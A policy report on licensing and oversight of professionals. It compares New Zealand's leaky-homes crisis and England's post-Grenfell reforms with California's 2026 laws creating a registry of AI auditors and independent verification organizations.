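In January 1993 New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code, which states what a building must achieve but not how to build it. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the aim was to make construction more innovative and efficient. A designer could follow an officially accepted method or propose an "alternative solution" and satisfy the checker that it met the code. The same reform let private certifiers compete with councils to check plans and inspect buildings.

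A Mediterranean style then became popular, partly because it fitted a larger house onto a plot. These houses had balconies enclosed in cladding, smooth outer walls of fiber cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene, and no eaves. Builders often fixed this "monolithic" cladding to the frame without a drainage gap, so rain blown into the joints could not drain out. From 1995 the framing timber was often untreated, which made it rot faster.

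In 2002 the national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, appointed three people to investigate. Their *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) describes frames in which substantial parts had rotted within two years. Houses had always leaked, according to the report, but traditional construction allowed for this and gave the water a way out. Many of the new houses lacked even flashings, the strips that carry water away from the joints around windows and decks.

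The rules on water were much vaguer than the rules on structure. Roofs and walls had to "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness", and the official method for verifying this in houses was nine lines long. Hunn and colleagues heard that inspectors concentrated on structure, where detailed standard solutions gave them something to check. Tables specifying nails and bracing, like California's, would not have solved this problem, because a frame that follows them exactly can still rot behind a leaking wall.

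No inspection was mandatory. The checker only had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the building complied. Officials accepted drawings that left out the flashings, and some councils judged their staff by how quickly they issued building consents (permits). As in Japan, private certifiers seemed to do no better or worse than councils.

Checkers also relied on product appraisals. The main appraiser, a building research organization called BRANZ, had appraised about 26 cladding systems. Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific rain penetration tests that supported those appraisals. The law provided for a stricter official accreditation, but the regulator had granted only 11 accreditations, none for cladding. Suppliers had little reason to apply because councils accepted appraisals, which were easier to get, without question. A certificate from an AI auditor could displace a stricter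 official review in the same way.

### What it cost and who paid

The national figures are forecasts, because the rot is inside the walls and many owners settled their claims under confidentiality agreements. In 2002 Hunn and colleagues made a rough estimate for apartments alone. They supposed that half of those with monolithic cladding would need repairs at $20,000 each, which came to between $120 million and $240 million for a decade of building. (All sums here are in New Zealand dollars.)

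Seven years later the consultants PwC, working for the government's building department, produced a far higher "consensus" forecast of 42,000 failures among homes built from 1992 to 2008, at a total cost of $11.3 billion. Layton says this total covers repairs, design, legal and other costs, in 2008 prices.

PwC's estimates ranged from 22,000 to 89,000 homes. The top figure came from an expert panel that included a homeowners' association and put the cost at almost $23 billion. Officials thought the panel had probably overstated the problem, according to Building Today's *Weathertightness*. Both forecasts imply roughly $260,000 to $270,000 per home, so the disagreement was almost entirely about how many homes would fail rather than the cost of fixing each one.

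Owners bore much of the cost. Ordinary insurance did not cover gradual rot, and by the time owners sued, many of the builders and designers had gone out of business or could not be found. Councils were jointly and severally liable with them, so if a court held a council and a bankrupt builder responsible, the council had to pay both shares.

In March 2010 the Court of Appeal decided that councils owed a duty of care to homeowners, whether or not they lived in the homes. Parliament then passed a rescue package. Central government and a participating council would each pay a quarter of the approved repair costs, and owners who accepted had to pay the other half and give up their right to sue the government or the council. Licensing the designers would have made it clearer who was responsible, but it would not have helped an owner whose designer had no money or insurance.

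The looser code may not have been a mistake, despite the size of the bill. Layton converts PwC's figure to 1991 prices, discounts it at 8% a year, and removes taxes and the leaks that would have happened anyway. This leaves about $1.4 billion, including an allowance for buildings other than homes. He calculates that a productivity gain of about 1.8% on the $77 billion of construction between 1993 and 2005 would have covered it. He discounts the repairs but apparently not the construction. Discounting both would raise the required gain to about 3.5%, if construction was spread evenly over those years. A gain that large is still conceivable, but Layton does not measure the actual gain and leaves out the harm to people's health.

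### How small risks add up

The expected loss from a class of buildings is the number of buildings, times the chance that each has a defect, times the cost of each defect. Hunn and colleagues give an average of about 22,500 new homes a year for 1997 to 2001. At that rate, New Zealand would have approved about 380,000 homes over the 17 years that PwC studied. With 42,000 failures, the chance of a defect was about 11%, and PwC's total implies a cost of about $269,000 each:

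380,000 homes × 11% × $269,000 ≈ $11.2 billion

This is about $30,000 for every home built, including the sound ones. A tower with a $100 million defect would attract far more attention than one leaking house, but the leaking houses together cost more than a hundred such defects would. A licensing rule based only on the harm one building can do leaves out the total harm from many small buildings.

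The expected loss also doesn't show whether many homes will fail at once. Monolithic cladding went onto about 41% of new homes, or roughly 9,200 a year. If each has a one in ten chance of failing, and each failure costs $269,000, the expected loss on one year's homes is about $250 million, whether the homes fail independently or many fail at once.

If the failures are independent, perhaps because one builder in ten is careless, the number of failed homes will nearly always be between 860 and 980, which insurers can plan for. But if all 9,200 homes use the same detail, and it has a one in ten chance of being faulty, there will usually be no failures but occasionally every home will fail, at a cost of about $2.5 billion. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but few builders or insurers could survive the loss of every home at once.

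New Zealand was somewhere between these extremes. The homes shared cladding systems and design features, but workmanship and exposure to rain varied, and many did not leak. (One AI model that thousands of businesses use could have a shared fault of this kind.)

When a fault is copied, each year it goes unrecognized adds thousands more homes. Layton cites Peter May, who argued in 2003 that the leaks would have happened under the old rules too, but that officials would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. May's evidence was that similar leaks had appeared in British Columbia and the United States, under quite different rules. New Zealand also had no formal way to tell policymakers about trends in housing defects, according to BRANZ's *A building pathology system in New Zealand*. A regulator that exempts small jobs from licensing would therefore still need to collect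 reports of what goes wrong in them.

### A license for small buildings

Hunn and colleagues mentioned a Tasmanian proposal for four levels of accredited practitioner, the lowest of which covered single homes of up to two stories, but they took no position on it. New Zealand later created "licensed building practitioners", who must carry out or supervise "restricted building work". This covers work on a home's main structure or its defenses against water, and the design of some fire safety systems in apartment buildings.

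The restriction covers houses, and apartment buildings under 10 meters high with no commercial units. It does not cover commercial buildings or taller apartment blocks, according to building.govt.nz's *Restricted building work (RBW)*. California does the reverse. New Zealand's choice makes sense if the aim is to protect buyers who cannot judge a building for themselves, since a company commissioning an office tower can hire its own experts.

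Homeowners can apply for an exemption to do restricted work on their own homes. Auckland Council warns that, otherwise, using unlicensed, unsupervised people for this work can lead to a fine of up to $20,000.

For designers, the scheme sorts buildings largely by how likely they are to leak. The *Building (Designation of Building Work Licensing Classes) Order 2010* (legislation.govt.nz) scores each side of a building on six risk factors. The table applies this scoring to two imaginary two-story houses in an area with moderate wind.

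| Risk factor | Plain house with wide eaves | Mediterranean-style house |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0 | 0 |
| Number of stories | 2 | 2 |
| Joint between roof and wall | 0 (eaves cover it) | 3 (parapet) |
| Width of eaves | 1 (over 600 mm) | 5 (none) |
| Shape and cladding | 0 (rectangle, one cladding) | 3 (complex shape, several claddings) |
| Deck | 0 (none) | 4 (enclosed, projecting from the upper story) |
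| Total | 3 | 17 |

A single home belongs in category 1, the simplest, if no side scores more than 12. The second house is therefore in category 2, even if it has the same floor area as the first. Category 3 is for buildings with at least 10 meters between the lowest and highest floors, except single homes.

This limit on scope reflects the danger more closely than a limit on floor area would. But its score is based largely on factors that Hunn and colleagues had seen in leaking buildings, so a similar score for AI systems would need a comparable record of failures.

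The design license has three "areas of practice", which match the three categories of building, and architects and chartered engineers automatically count as holding the highest. These grades are looser than Japan's because, since 2010, a single design license has covered all three categories, and the area of practice records what the designer has shown the competence to do. PlaceMakers' *design licence for medium density* warns that someone assessed only for area 1 who designs a building with a high risk score may face discipline for working beyond their competence. Designers therefore have to judge the limits of their own competence, and a disciplinary board may later disagree.

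When the 2010 order took effect, the license gave the public a list of assessed practitioners and made it an offense to falsely claim to be on it. It did not yet reserve any work for license holders. By this report's definitions, New Zealand started with certification and later turned it into a license. A government that wanted to license AI auditors but had few of them could do the same.

More recently, New Zealand has relaxed the official check on some small homes. As of January 2026, its "granny flats exemption" lets people build a small standalone dwelling of up to 70 square meters (about 750 square feet) without a building consent, if it meets set conditions. Licensed people must still design and build it, or supervise the work, according to building.govt.nz's *LBP licence classes*. New Zealand thus relies on the license for these flats, whereas California relies on the plan check for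 small houses. If many builders copied a flat with a hidden fault, councils would have fewer chances to notice.

### Would licensed designers have prevented the leaks?

There is a good case that licensing designers would not have prevented the leaks. Architects, the most highly trained designers in the housing market, were drawing one-off houses with complex roofs, enclosed balconies and little or no eaves. Hunn and colleagues report that architecture schools rarely asked students for details that showed whether a design could be built, let alone whether it would keep water out. A license based on that training would have admitted people who made the same mistakes.

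The standard houses that large building companies sold by the hundred generally did not have these leaks. This seems to be because the companies reused designs and details that had already worked, whatever the designer's credentials. But copying also spread the faults of the new cladding.

Many of the faults also arose on the building site. A large project could have more than 50 subcontractors, often with nobody overseeing how the trades' work fitted together. A better drawing would not have helped if the installer didn't understand why a window needed a flashing.

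But the materials and the inspectors explain less than this view suggests. Building Today points out that timber frames rot because the cladding leaks, so untreated timber made the damage worse but did not let the water in. Hunn and colleagues wanted inspection improved but did not consider it a fundamental cause. They thought foreseeing a complex building's problems from its early drawings would take a skilled inspector, and probably a skilled designer too. Design was therefore a large part of the problem, even if the existing training would not have fixed it.

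A licensing board might have helped by passing on warnings. Vancouver had stopped most construction with one of these cladding systems in January 1996, when New Zealand's boom in such houses was just beginning. A board that followed events abroad could have required every designer to learn about drainage gaps and flashings years before 2002. But a New Zealand board might not have done so, since the country's own building researchers were slow to believe that local products and practices could be at fault.

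New Zealand's eventual scheme licenses carpenters, roofers and plasterers as well as designers, which fits these causes better than a license for designers alone. It has not ended the leaks. BRANZ's *Weathertightness* refers to several studies that found problems in houses less than ten years old, and its *Industry perceptions of weathertightness failure in residential construction* (2020) reports that people in the industry described what amounted to a systems failure. Those opinions concern why leaks persist and do not compare leak rates before and after licensing. Other building rules changed over the same years, so even a fall in the rate would not show how much licensing had contributed.

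## England: a protected title, open practice and a height line

England protects the title "architect" but lets anyone design a building, as New Zealand did when its houses leaked. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. England's response concentrated on tall residential buildings, which now need a national regulator's approval before construction starts, whereas New Zealand had licensed designers and builders. England also began to register building inspectors, in classes that resemble Japan's grades of architect.

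### What the title restricts

Under section 20 of the *Architects Act 1997*, which covers the whole UK, only people on the official register may practice or do business under a name containing the word "architect". The Act makes exceptions for naval architects, landscape architects and golf-course architects. A company may use the word if a registered architect controls its architectural work and holds no similar position at another company, and if a registered architect does or supervises that work at each office.

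The Architects Registration Board (ARB) keeps the register. Misusing the title is a criminal offense, but ARB's *Reporting misuse of the title architect* explains that the law protects only the word "architect", so the board cannot investigate people who use "architecture" or "architectural". The drafter whom California fined $1,000 for offering "architectural" services could have advertised them freely in London.

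The Act does not restrict who can design buildings. According to Designing Buildings' *The Architects Act*, people who are not architects commonly do so in the UK. The Act would let them design a hospital or a 40-story tower. Their designs must still comply with the building regulations, and someone else usually checks them in a process called building control.

ARB's *What we do to regulate use of the title 'architect'* defends the arrangement as a protection against dishonesty. The Act stops people from misleading the public by calling themselves architects when they are not, and anyone can search the register to check whether an architect is genuine. On this view, clients mainly need accurate information. A homeowner who wants a small extension can knowingly hire a cheaper designer who is not an architect, and building control will apply the same rules to the plans.

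That defense works less well for people who are not the client, such as a tower's tenants, who did not choose its designer and have no reason to search the register. Title protection also makes discipline weak, because someone ARB removes from the register can still design buildings under another job title. The government has accepted this kind of argument for fire engineers, who work out how fire would spread through a building and how people would escape. Jessica Tresham, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the government will regulate both the title and the function of "fire engineer" to strengthen public safety and professional accountability.

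A protected title for AI auditors would have the same limitation. It would inform the developer who hires the auditor, but most people a dangerous model could harm would have no part in choosing the auditor.

### Registered architects worked on Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower had 24 stories. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, contractors covered it with aluminum panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The fire began in a kitchen and spread up the outside of the building.

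The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, led by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. It found that the architects, Studio E, bore a very significant degree of responsibility for the disaster. Studio E was responsible for designing the outer wall but did not recognize that the panels were dangerous, and it had no experience of putting new cladding on a residential tower. The Inquiry also criticized the fire engineers, Exova, who never finished their fire safety strategy for the refurbished building.

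The local council, Kensington and Chelsea, provided building control. The Inquiry found that it had failed to examine the design and the choice of materials properly, and so shared responsibility for the building's dangerous condition. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up on the Inquiry's recommendation, said the council also had a conflict of interest. Councils lead large building projects of their own and also enforce the rules on them.

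The Inquiry thought the problem extended well beyond one council. It found that many clients, contractors "and even architects" saw building control mainly as a source of advice and assistance. It attributed this partly to private inspectors and councils competing for work, which gave both a reason to keep clients happy.

A law reserving tower design for architects would not have excluded Studio E, since it was an architects' practice. Unlike the Japanese forgeries, the Grenfell case is mainly about competence for a particular task. A person can have all the general training a profession requires and still know too little about cladding on towers. A single license for all AI auditors would carry the same risk.

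The Inquiry did not recommend reserving building design for architects. It asked ARB and the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA), the main professional body, to review whether their changes to architects' education since the fire were sufficient. In the separate criminal investigation, the police had sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 companies and organizations, including the council and the housing ministry, by October 2026, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026).

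### A duty to be competent, without a list of competent people

The Building Safety Act 2022 was Parliament's main response to the fire. Under rules that took effect in October 2023, anyone who designs or builds must have the skills, knowledge, experience and behavior that the job requires. The client must take reasonable steps to check this before appointing them. On a project with more than one contractor, the client must also appoint a "principal designer" to manage the design work and a "principal contractor" to manage construction. These duties apply to ordinary houses as well as towers.

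A principal designer does not have to be an architect, and the state keeps no list of people competent to do the job. This makes the duty more flexible than a license. An architect who has designed only schools may be competent to take the role on another school but not on a tower, and the duty reflects that difference where a general license would not. But the duty depends on the client's judgment, and a client who knows little about fire safety is poorly placed to tell whether a designer knows enough about it.

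The Inquiry recommended two further requirements for tall residential buildings. A senior manager of the principal designer would sign a statement that the firm has taken all reasonable steps to make the design safe, and principal contractors would need a license to work on these buildings. The government accepted both recommendations, but the *Progress report May 2026* (2026) scheduled any regulations on the designer's statement for 2029 and legislation on contractor licensing for between 2027 and 2029.

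The contractor's license would be England's nearest equivalent to the tiered licenses in California and Japan, since a firm would need it only for buildings above a certain height. But it would restrict the company that manages construction and leave design open.

### Eighteen meters or seven stories

The height line comes from the definition of a "higher-risk building", which has at least two residential units and is either at least 18 meters (about 59 feet) high or at least seven stories tall. *Definition of higher-risk buildings*, a policy paper from December 2025, sets out the exceptions, which differ between construction and occupation.

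| Building that reaches 18 meters or seven stories | Stricter rules for design and construction? | Stricter rules once occupied? |
|---|---|---|
| Building with two or more homes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital or care home | Yes | No |
| Building that is entirely a hotel, a military barracks or a secure residential institution such as a prison | No | No |
| Office building with no homes | No | No |

The definition therefore excludes a six-story block 17.5 meters high with 60 flats but includes a seven-story office building with two flats on the top floor.

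England regulates higher-risk buildings much more strictly than lower ones. Under the older rules, which still apply to lower buildings, work could begin before a council had approved the plans, and if the council did not reply in time, the law treated the plans as approved. Private inspectors did not have to assess plans at all. The *Definition of higher-risk buildings* (2025) explains that the Building Safety Regulator must approve a higher-risk building's design before work starts, and must also approve major changes during the work. Nobody may move into a new higher-risk building until the regulator has certified that it complies. The people who manage the building afterward must register it, assess its risks and report certain safety incidents.

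The threshold was originally going to be higher. Judith Hackitt, an engineer who led a review of building safety after the fire, recommended ten stories. In her figures, residential buildings of ten or more stories had over twice the fire rate of lower ones and about three times as many deaths per 1,000 fires. But many respondents to the government's first consultation thought a ten-story threshold would leave out too many mid-rise buildings.

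The government then looked at fires per building and found 9 per 1,000 apartment blocks of any height, 43 per 1,000 for blocks between 18 and 30 meters, and 366 per 1,000 for blocks of at least 30 meters. Some of that increase must come from taller blocks having more homes, and so more kitchens where a fire can start. Its advisers, including Hackitt, also said that cheaper measures such as alarms and sprinklers could usually make blocks below 18 meters safe enough. The seven-story test came later, because people worried that developers would design around a limit based on height alone. If a developer squeezed an extra floor under 18 meters, that floor would still count toward the seven.

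The Inquiry called a definition based only on height "essentially arbitrary in nature". It thought the building's use was more relevant, especially whether it was likely to contain vulnerable people who would have trouble getting out. It asked for an urgent review of the definition.

The regulator completed a review of the definition in February 2025, and the government published the result that December. They kept the definition because they found too little evidence for changing it. The main figures, which cover fires in flats in the 15 years to March 2025, provide only limited support for that conclusion.

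| Height of the block of flats | Deaths per 1,000 fires |
|---|---|
| 1–3 stories | 5.7 |
| 4–9 stories | 4.3 |
| 10 or more stories | 10.8 |

The policy paper describes height as directly correlated with the risk of death, but the lowest blocks have a higher rate than the middle group. The figures also combine blocks of four to six stories with blocks of seven to nine, so they cannot show whether seven stories is the right limit.

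The rate for the tallest blocks includes Grenfell. If those blocks had about 11,000 fires over the 15 years, or some 740 a year, removing Grenfell's 72 deaths would lower their rate to 4.3, the same as for the middle group. Rules meant to prevent that kind of disaster should take Grenfell into account, but a single fire in a 24-story building supports a limit of seven, ten or fifteen stories equally well.

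The Inquiry's alternative also has difficulties. Over the same period, hospitals and other medical buildings had 0.82 deaths per 1,000 fires, far fewer than flats, although many of their occupants could not leave without help. Staff and alarms probably explain much of the difference, so use is also an imperfect guide to danger unless the law accounts for safeguards. Many vulnerable people also live in ordinary flats, and a designer cannot know who will live there in ten years. The government wanted objective, measurable criteria, and height meets that requirement even if, like training compute in AI laws, it is only a proxy for danger.

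The definition could still change. MHCLG's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026), the housing ministry's annual report on its reforms, commits the regulator to reviewing the definition at least once a year. RIBA (2025) has asked the government to extend it to assembly buildings and temporary leisure establishments.

On December 7, 2026, the government also opened an independent review of the whole system, led by Jennifer Rubin. EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026) reports that she will consider which buildings should count as higher-risk and whether compliance costs are proportionate to the risk. Her final report is due by September 2027. The 2022 Act requires such a review, so its launch does not mean that ministers have decided to move the limit.

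### Fire engineers and architects in late 2026

Reform of fire engineering has gone further than reform of architecture. The Inquiry recommended legal protection for the profession, with an independent body to set standards, keep a register and regulate conduct. In December 2025, an expert panel published a statement of what a competent fire engineer should know and be able to do. The *Progress report May 2026* sets out plans for a public consultation in the last three months of 2026 and legislation between 2027 and 2029.

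The government is trying to train more fire engineers before it reserves work for them. New master's-level courses are due in 2027. The Inquiry also wanted a registered fire engineer to write the fire safety strategy for every higher-risk building, but the government has made that depend on having enough competent engineers. This delay leaves the work open for longer to people whose competence nobody has checked, but reserving it at once could have stopped projects for lack of anyone allowed to do it.

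A similar change is planned for fire risk assessors, who examine existing buildings. MHCLG plans to require every assessor to have their competence verified by an accredited certification body. Although this is called certification, it would be a license because it would be mandatory. Private bodies would test individuals, and the state would rely on accreditation to check those bodies.

Architects still have only a protected title. ARB has made continuing training compulsory, and 2025 was the first year in which every architect had to comply, according to ARB's *Continuing Professional Development in 2025* (2026). It has also strengthened the fire safety content of architects' initial education. These changes apply only to registered architects, so unregistered designers can ignore them.

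In May 2026 the ministry asked for evidence on how to regulate all the building professions. CIAT, the architectural technologists' professional body, notes in *MHCLG Professions Strategy call for evidence* (2026) that the call does not propose regulating functions, which the government will consider separately. ARB (2026) said it would keep working with the ministry on strengthening its own legislation. The call closed in August, and MHCLG promises a strategy in spring 2027 (*Call for Evidence*, 2026). The government could therefore still reserve practice for architects in England, but it has not yet proposed doing so.

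### Inspectors in classes

The 2022 Act did create a license, officially called registration, for the people who check buildings. Since April 2024, only a registered building inspector may assess plans or inspect work for a building control body in England. The Building Safety Regulator keeps the register and sorts inspectors into four classes.

| Class | Role | Independent test of competence? |
|---|---|---|
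| 1 | Trainee, who works under supervision | No |
| 2 | Building inspector | Yes |
| 3 | Specialist building inspector | Yes |
| 4 | Technical manager, who oversees building control work | Yes |

Inspectors in classes 2 and 3 also hold categories, from A to H, that determine which buildings they may work on without supervision. Category A covers single-household homes less than 7.5 meters high. Later categories add flats, other uses and greater heights, and category H covers higher-risk buildings.

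England has graded limits much like Japan's, but applies them to the people who check buildings rather than those who design them. Someone with no qualifications may lawfully design a four-story block of flats if they are competent to do it, but an inspector who holds only category A may not check it alone. This is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that a country can license checkers in tiers without first licensing the people who build. It also suggests that one profession can have categories for different kinds of system, though the building categories depend on a century of experience with which buildings are hard to check.

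Independent bodies approved by the regulator assess the inspectors. Depending on the body, an inspector may have to sit an exam, submit evidence from past work or attend an interview. Registration lasts four years, and to renew it inspectors have to show that they are still competent.

Registration strained the supply of inspectors when it began. Industry bodies warned that experienced inspectors would retire rather than take a test late in their careers. As the April 6, 2024 deadline approached, many inspectors had not finished their assessments, so the regulator gave those who had enrolled another 13 weeks, until July 6. Without the extension, people who had checked buildings for decades would have had to stop or work under supervision as trainees.

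Two years later the Building Control Independent Panel still found too few inspectors, particularly in councils. Registration is probably not the main cause. The panel, which Hackitt chaired, described years of neglect and financial pressure on councils, and it counted registration among the real improvements since the fire. But a new license is harder to introduce in a profession already short of people, and a graded license can leave too few people in the top grade even when the total looks adequate.

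### Who chooses the inspector

The Building Safety Regulator is the only building control authority for higher-risk buildings, so the client for such a building cannot choose who checks it. For other buildings, the client can use the local council or hire one of about 80 private companies, called registered building control approvers. The council or company then assigns an inspector.

The private companies have no duty to enforce the rules. If a company cannot continue with a project, responsibility returns to the council, which may have to take over a half-finished building it has never inspected. The panel found some evidence that companies had underpriced jobs and inspected them too little, sometimes under pressure from clients. It linked this to the financial weakness that led some companies to close.

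A test of competence does not remove these pressures. The panel praised the inspectors as skilled and committed, but concluded that the system relied too heavily on their professionalism to resist pressure from employers and clients. It said nobody designing a system from scratch would let clients "choose their own regulator".

The panel proposed to end that choice eventually. Fewer, larger public bodies would take over the councils' statutory role, and the people checking a building would no longer depend on a council that might own it. According to Tresham, an independent system would allocate work by risk, competence and capacity. Until then, clients could still state a preference, and private companies could still offer services. The government has published only an initial response.

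Assigning inspectors to buildings would make the inspectors' classes more useful, because whoever assigns the work could match a difficult building to someone qualified to check it. An AI developer that hires its own auditor is making the kind of choice that the panel wants to take away from builders. The UK's planned certification for AI assurance workers is voluntary and would not change who appoints them.

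## California's registry of AI auditors and its verification organizations

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside audits of AI. They are a weaker version of England's system for buildings, which licenses the people who check buildings but not the people who design them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom connected the laws to concerns about recent AI incidents.

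Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI, but it doesn't restrict any work to them (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Neither law distinguishes between models by how powerful they are.

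### Registration without an exam

The state's Government Operations Agency will run the registry. To register, an auditor must give the agency its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of itself and its services of up to 500 words. The most demanding requirement is a standard operating procedure that names the standards the auditor applies and explains the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. The auditor may redact trade secrets, and it must report important changes within 90 days.

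AB 1405 requires no exam, degree or minimum experience, and it does not mention any power to refuse an applicant who supplies the required information. Auditors list their certifications but do not need to have any. By contrast, a California architect needs eight years of education and training.

The law does require competence once an audit begins. The people a registered auditor assigns must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialized expertise. This suits AI auditing, because a firm can pair an accountant with a biosecurity specialist. But the firm decides whether its team is good enough, and the state would probably learn of a mistake only after a complaint. England's rules for building designers at least require the client to check their competence before hiring them.

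In the National Governors Association's terms, this is registration, not licensing. The agency's website must state that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement. But auditors must show their registration number in all advertising for covered audits, and some clients will presumably take the number as a sign of quality.

The ban on unregistered auditing is also weaker than California's ban on unlicensed architecture, under which violations are a misdemeanor. AB 1405 sets no fine or jail term for an unregistered auditor, and its provisions on investigation and removal concern auditors already on the registry. Prosecutors could perhaps rely on the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

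The agency could make the scheme stricter later, as happened in stages with New Zealand's scheme for building designers. It can adopt regulations, and registered auditors must comply with any additional professional standards it sets, including standards of competence. If it required the leader of each audit to have passed a particular exam, the registry would be close to a license. It is less clear whether the agency could keep someone off the registry for failing such an exam.

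Timing may cause trouble sooner, because the agency has until January 1, 2029 to open the registry and the ban begins the same day. If the agency uses all its time, every working auditor will have to register at once. England had to extend a similar deadline for its building inspectors, though they also had tests to finish.

Registration fees could also be a burden for small auditors. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the agency $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law caps annual fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 registered auditors had to cover $5 million, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might not. The final scheme may well cost less, and the Legislature could pay for part of it.

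### Independence, reports and removal

AB 1405 is much more specific about independence than about skill. An auditor may not accept an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. The auditor also may not evaluate its own work, such as a safety control it designed or operated for the client.

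People working on an audit also may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way. A firm may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An earlier draft, also described in CalMatters, would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this, so an auditor could accept such a job days after finishing an audit, as long as they had not sought or discussed it during the audit. The earlier rule would have been a useful safeguard, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient long before any negotiation starts.

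The developer also still chooses and pays its auditor, which is the kind of arrangement that England's building control panel wanted to end.

After the audit, the client receives a report that must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with the documentation needed to support them
- for each deficiency, measures that would reasonably address it, if appropriate
- whether the client has implemented and followed its internal safety standards, as far as they fall within the scope
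- the limitations of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access
- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law

The item on limitations may be the most useful. Unlike the Japanese architects who submitted Aneha's calculations without checking them, a California auditor that relies on a developer's unverified claim about something important should have to disclose that it did not verify the claim.

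AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access to a developer's models or records. An auditor that sees very little can still issue a lawful report if it describes what it did not see. The report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. A developer can therefore keep a bad report private unless another law requires disclosure. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators could examine them after an accident.

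The "AI auditor" that signs can be a company, whereas in architecture a named person stamps the plans and can lose a license over them. Under the law, the company risks its registration instead.

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not stop their employees from doing so or retaliate against those who do. The agency may then investigate. A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the state Attorney General, but the agency must first give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Removal would end the auditor's right to do covered audits, a stronger sanction than losing the title "architect" in England. But the law sets no waiting period before a removed auditor can register again.

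### Accountants follow their own rules

Accountants with a California license or practice permit must also register, but the law treats them separately in most other respects. Their covered audit reports count as meeting the rules on contents if the reports address the required subjects and the accountants follow their own professional standards. These include the state's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and standards for attestation, which means formally vouching for someone else's claims. Following these standards also satisfies the rules on independence and competence.

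Discipline also differs for accountants. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports its findings to the agency.

Thus, only the accountants in this scheme are certain to hold a license, and they earned it in another field. Their exemption is reasonable for independence, since accounting has had detailed rules on it for decades, but harder to justify for competence. The accountants' code requires them to be competent for the work they take on, but an accountancy board may have little idea whether a firm tested a model's safeguards properly.

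### An audit can be covered even if no law requires it

Whether an AI audit is covered depends on whether the controls are legally necessary, and the audit itself can be voluntary. The final law is therefore broader than the July 2025 version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described as setting minimum standards for audits conducted under state statutes.

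The difference matters most for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A draft would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year, but the final act does not. Because compliance with the framework is a legal duty, though, a firm voluntarily hired to check it would probably be conducting a covered AI audit.

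That is the compliance review that Homewood and colleagues described. Their adequacy review judges the framework itself and mostly does not concern legal compliance. Anyone would therefore probably still be allowed to conduct it, although it requires at least as much expertise as a compliance review.

AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party, but its ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. Read literally, the ban could cover a developer's own compliance staff, who could never meet the independence rules. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that, and the agency could settle the point by regulation.

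Another, more troublesome clause prevents the law from affecting any audit required by another statute or regulation that takes effect earlier. This may mean only that such audits can go ahead before the registry opens. But it could also keep them outside the registry permanently, which would exempt the first mandatory AI audits from a law that seems designed to cover them.

### How an auditor becomes an IVO

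Under SB 813, organizations apply to be designated as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. There is no deadline for designating the first IVO.

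An applicant will submit its qualifications, evidence that it meets the criteria, and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It must also supply any documents the agency needs to verify these claims. The agency must consider at least four things about the applicant:

- whether it can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment
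- whether it has people with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses, including in its operations and management

An IVO may accept payment from a company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

The agency's suspension procedures must cover failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, doubtful conduct and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is an unusual ground for professional discipline but a sensible one here, because an assessor may hold details of how to bypass a dangerous model's safeguards. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. SB 813 does not require these reports to include assessment results.

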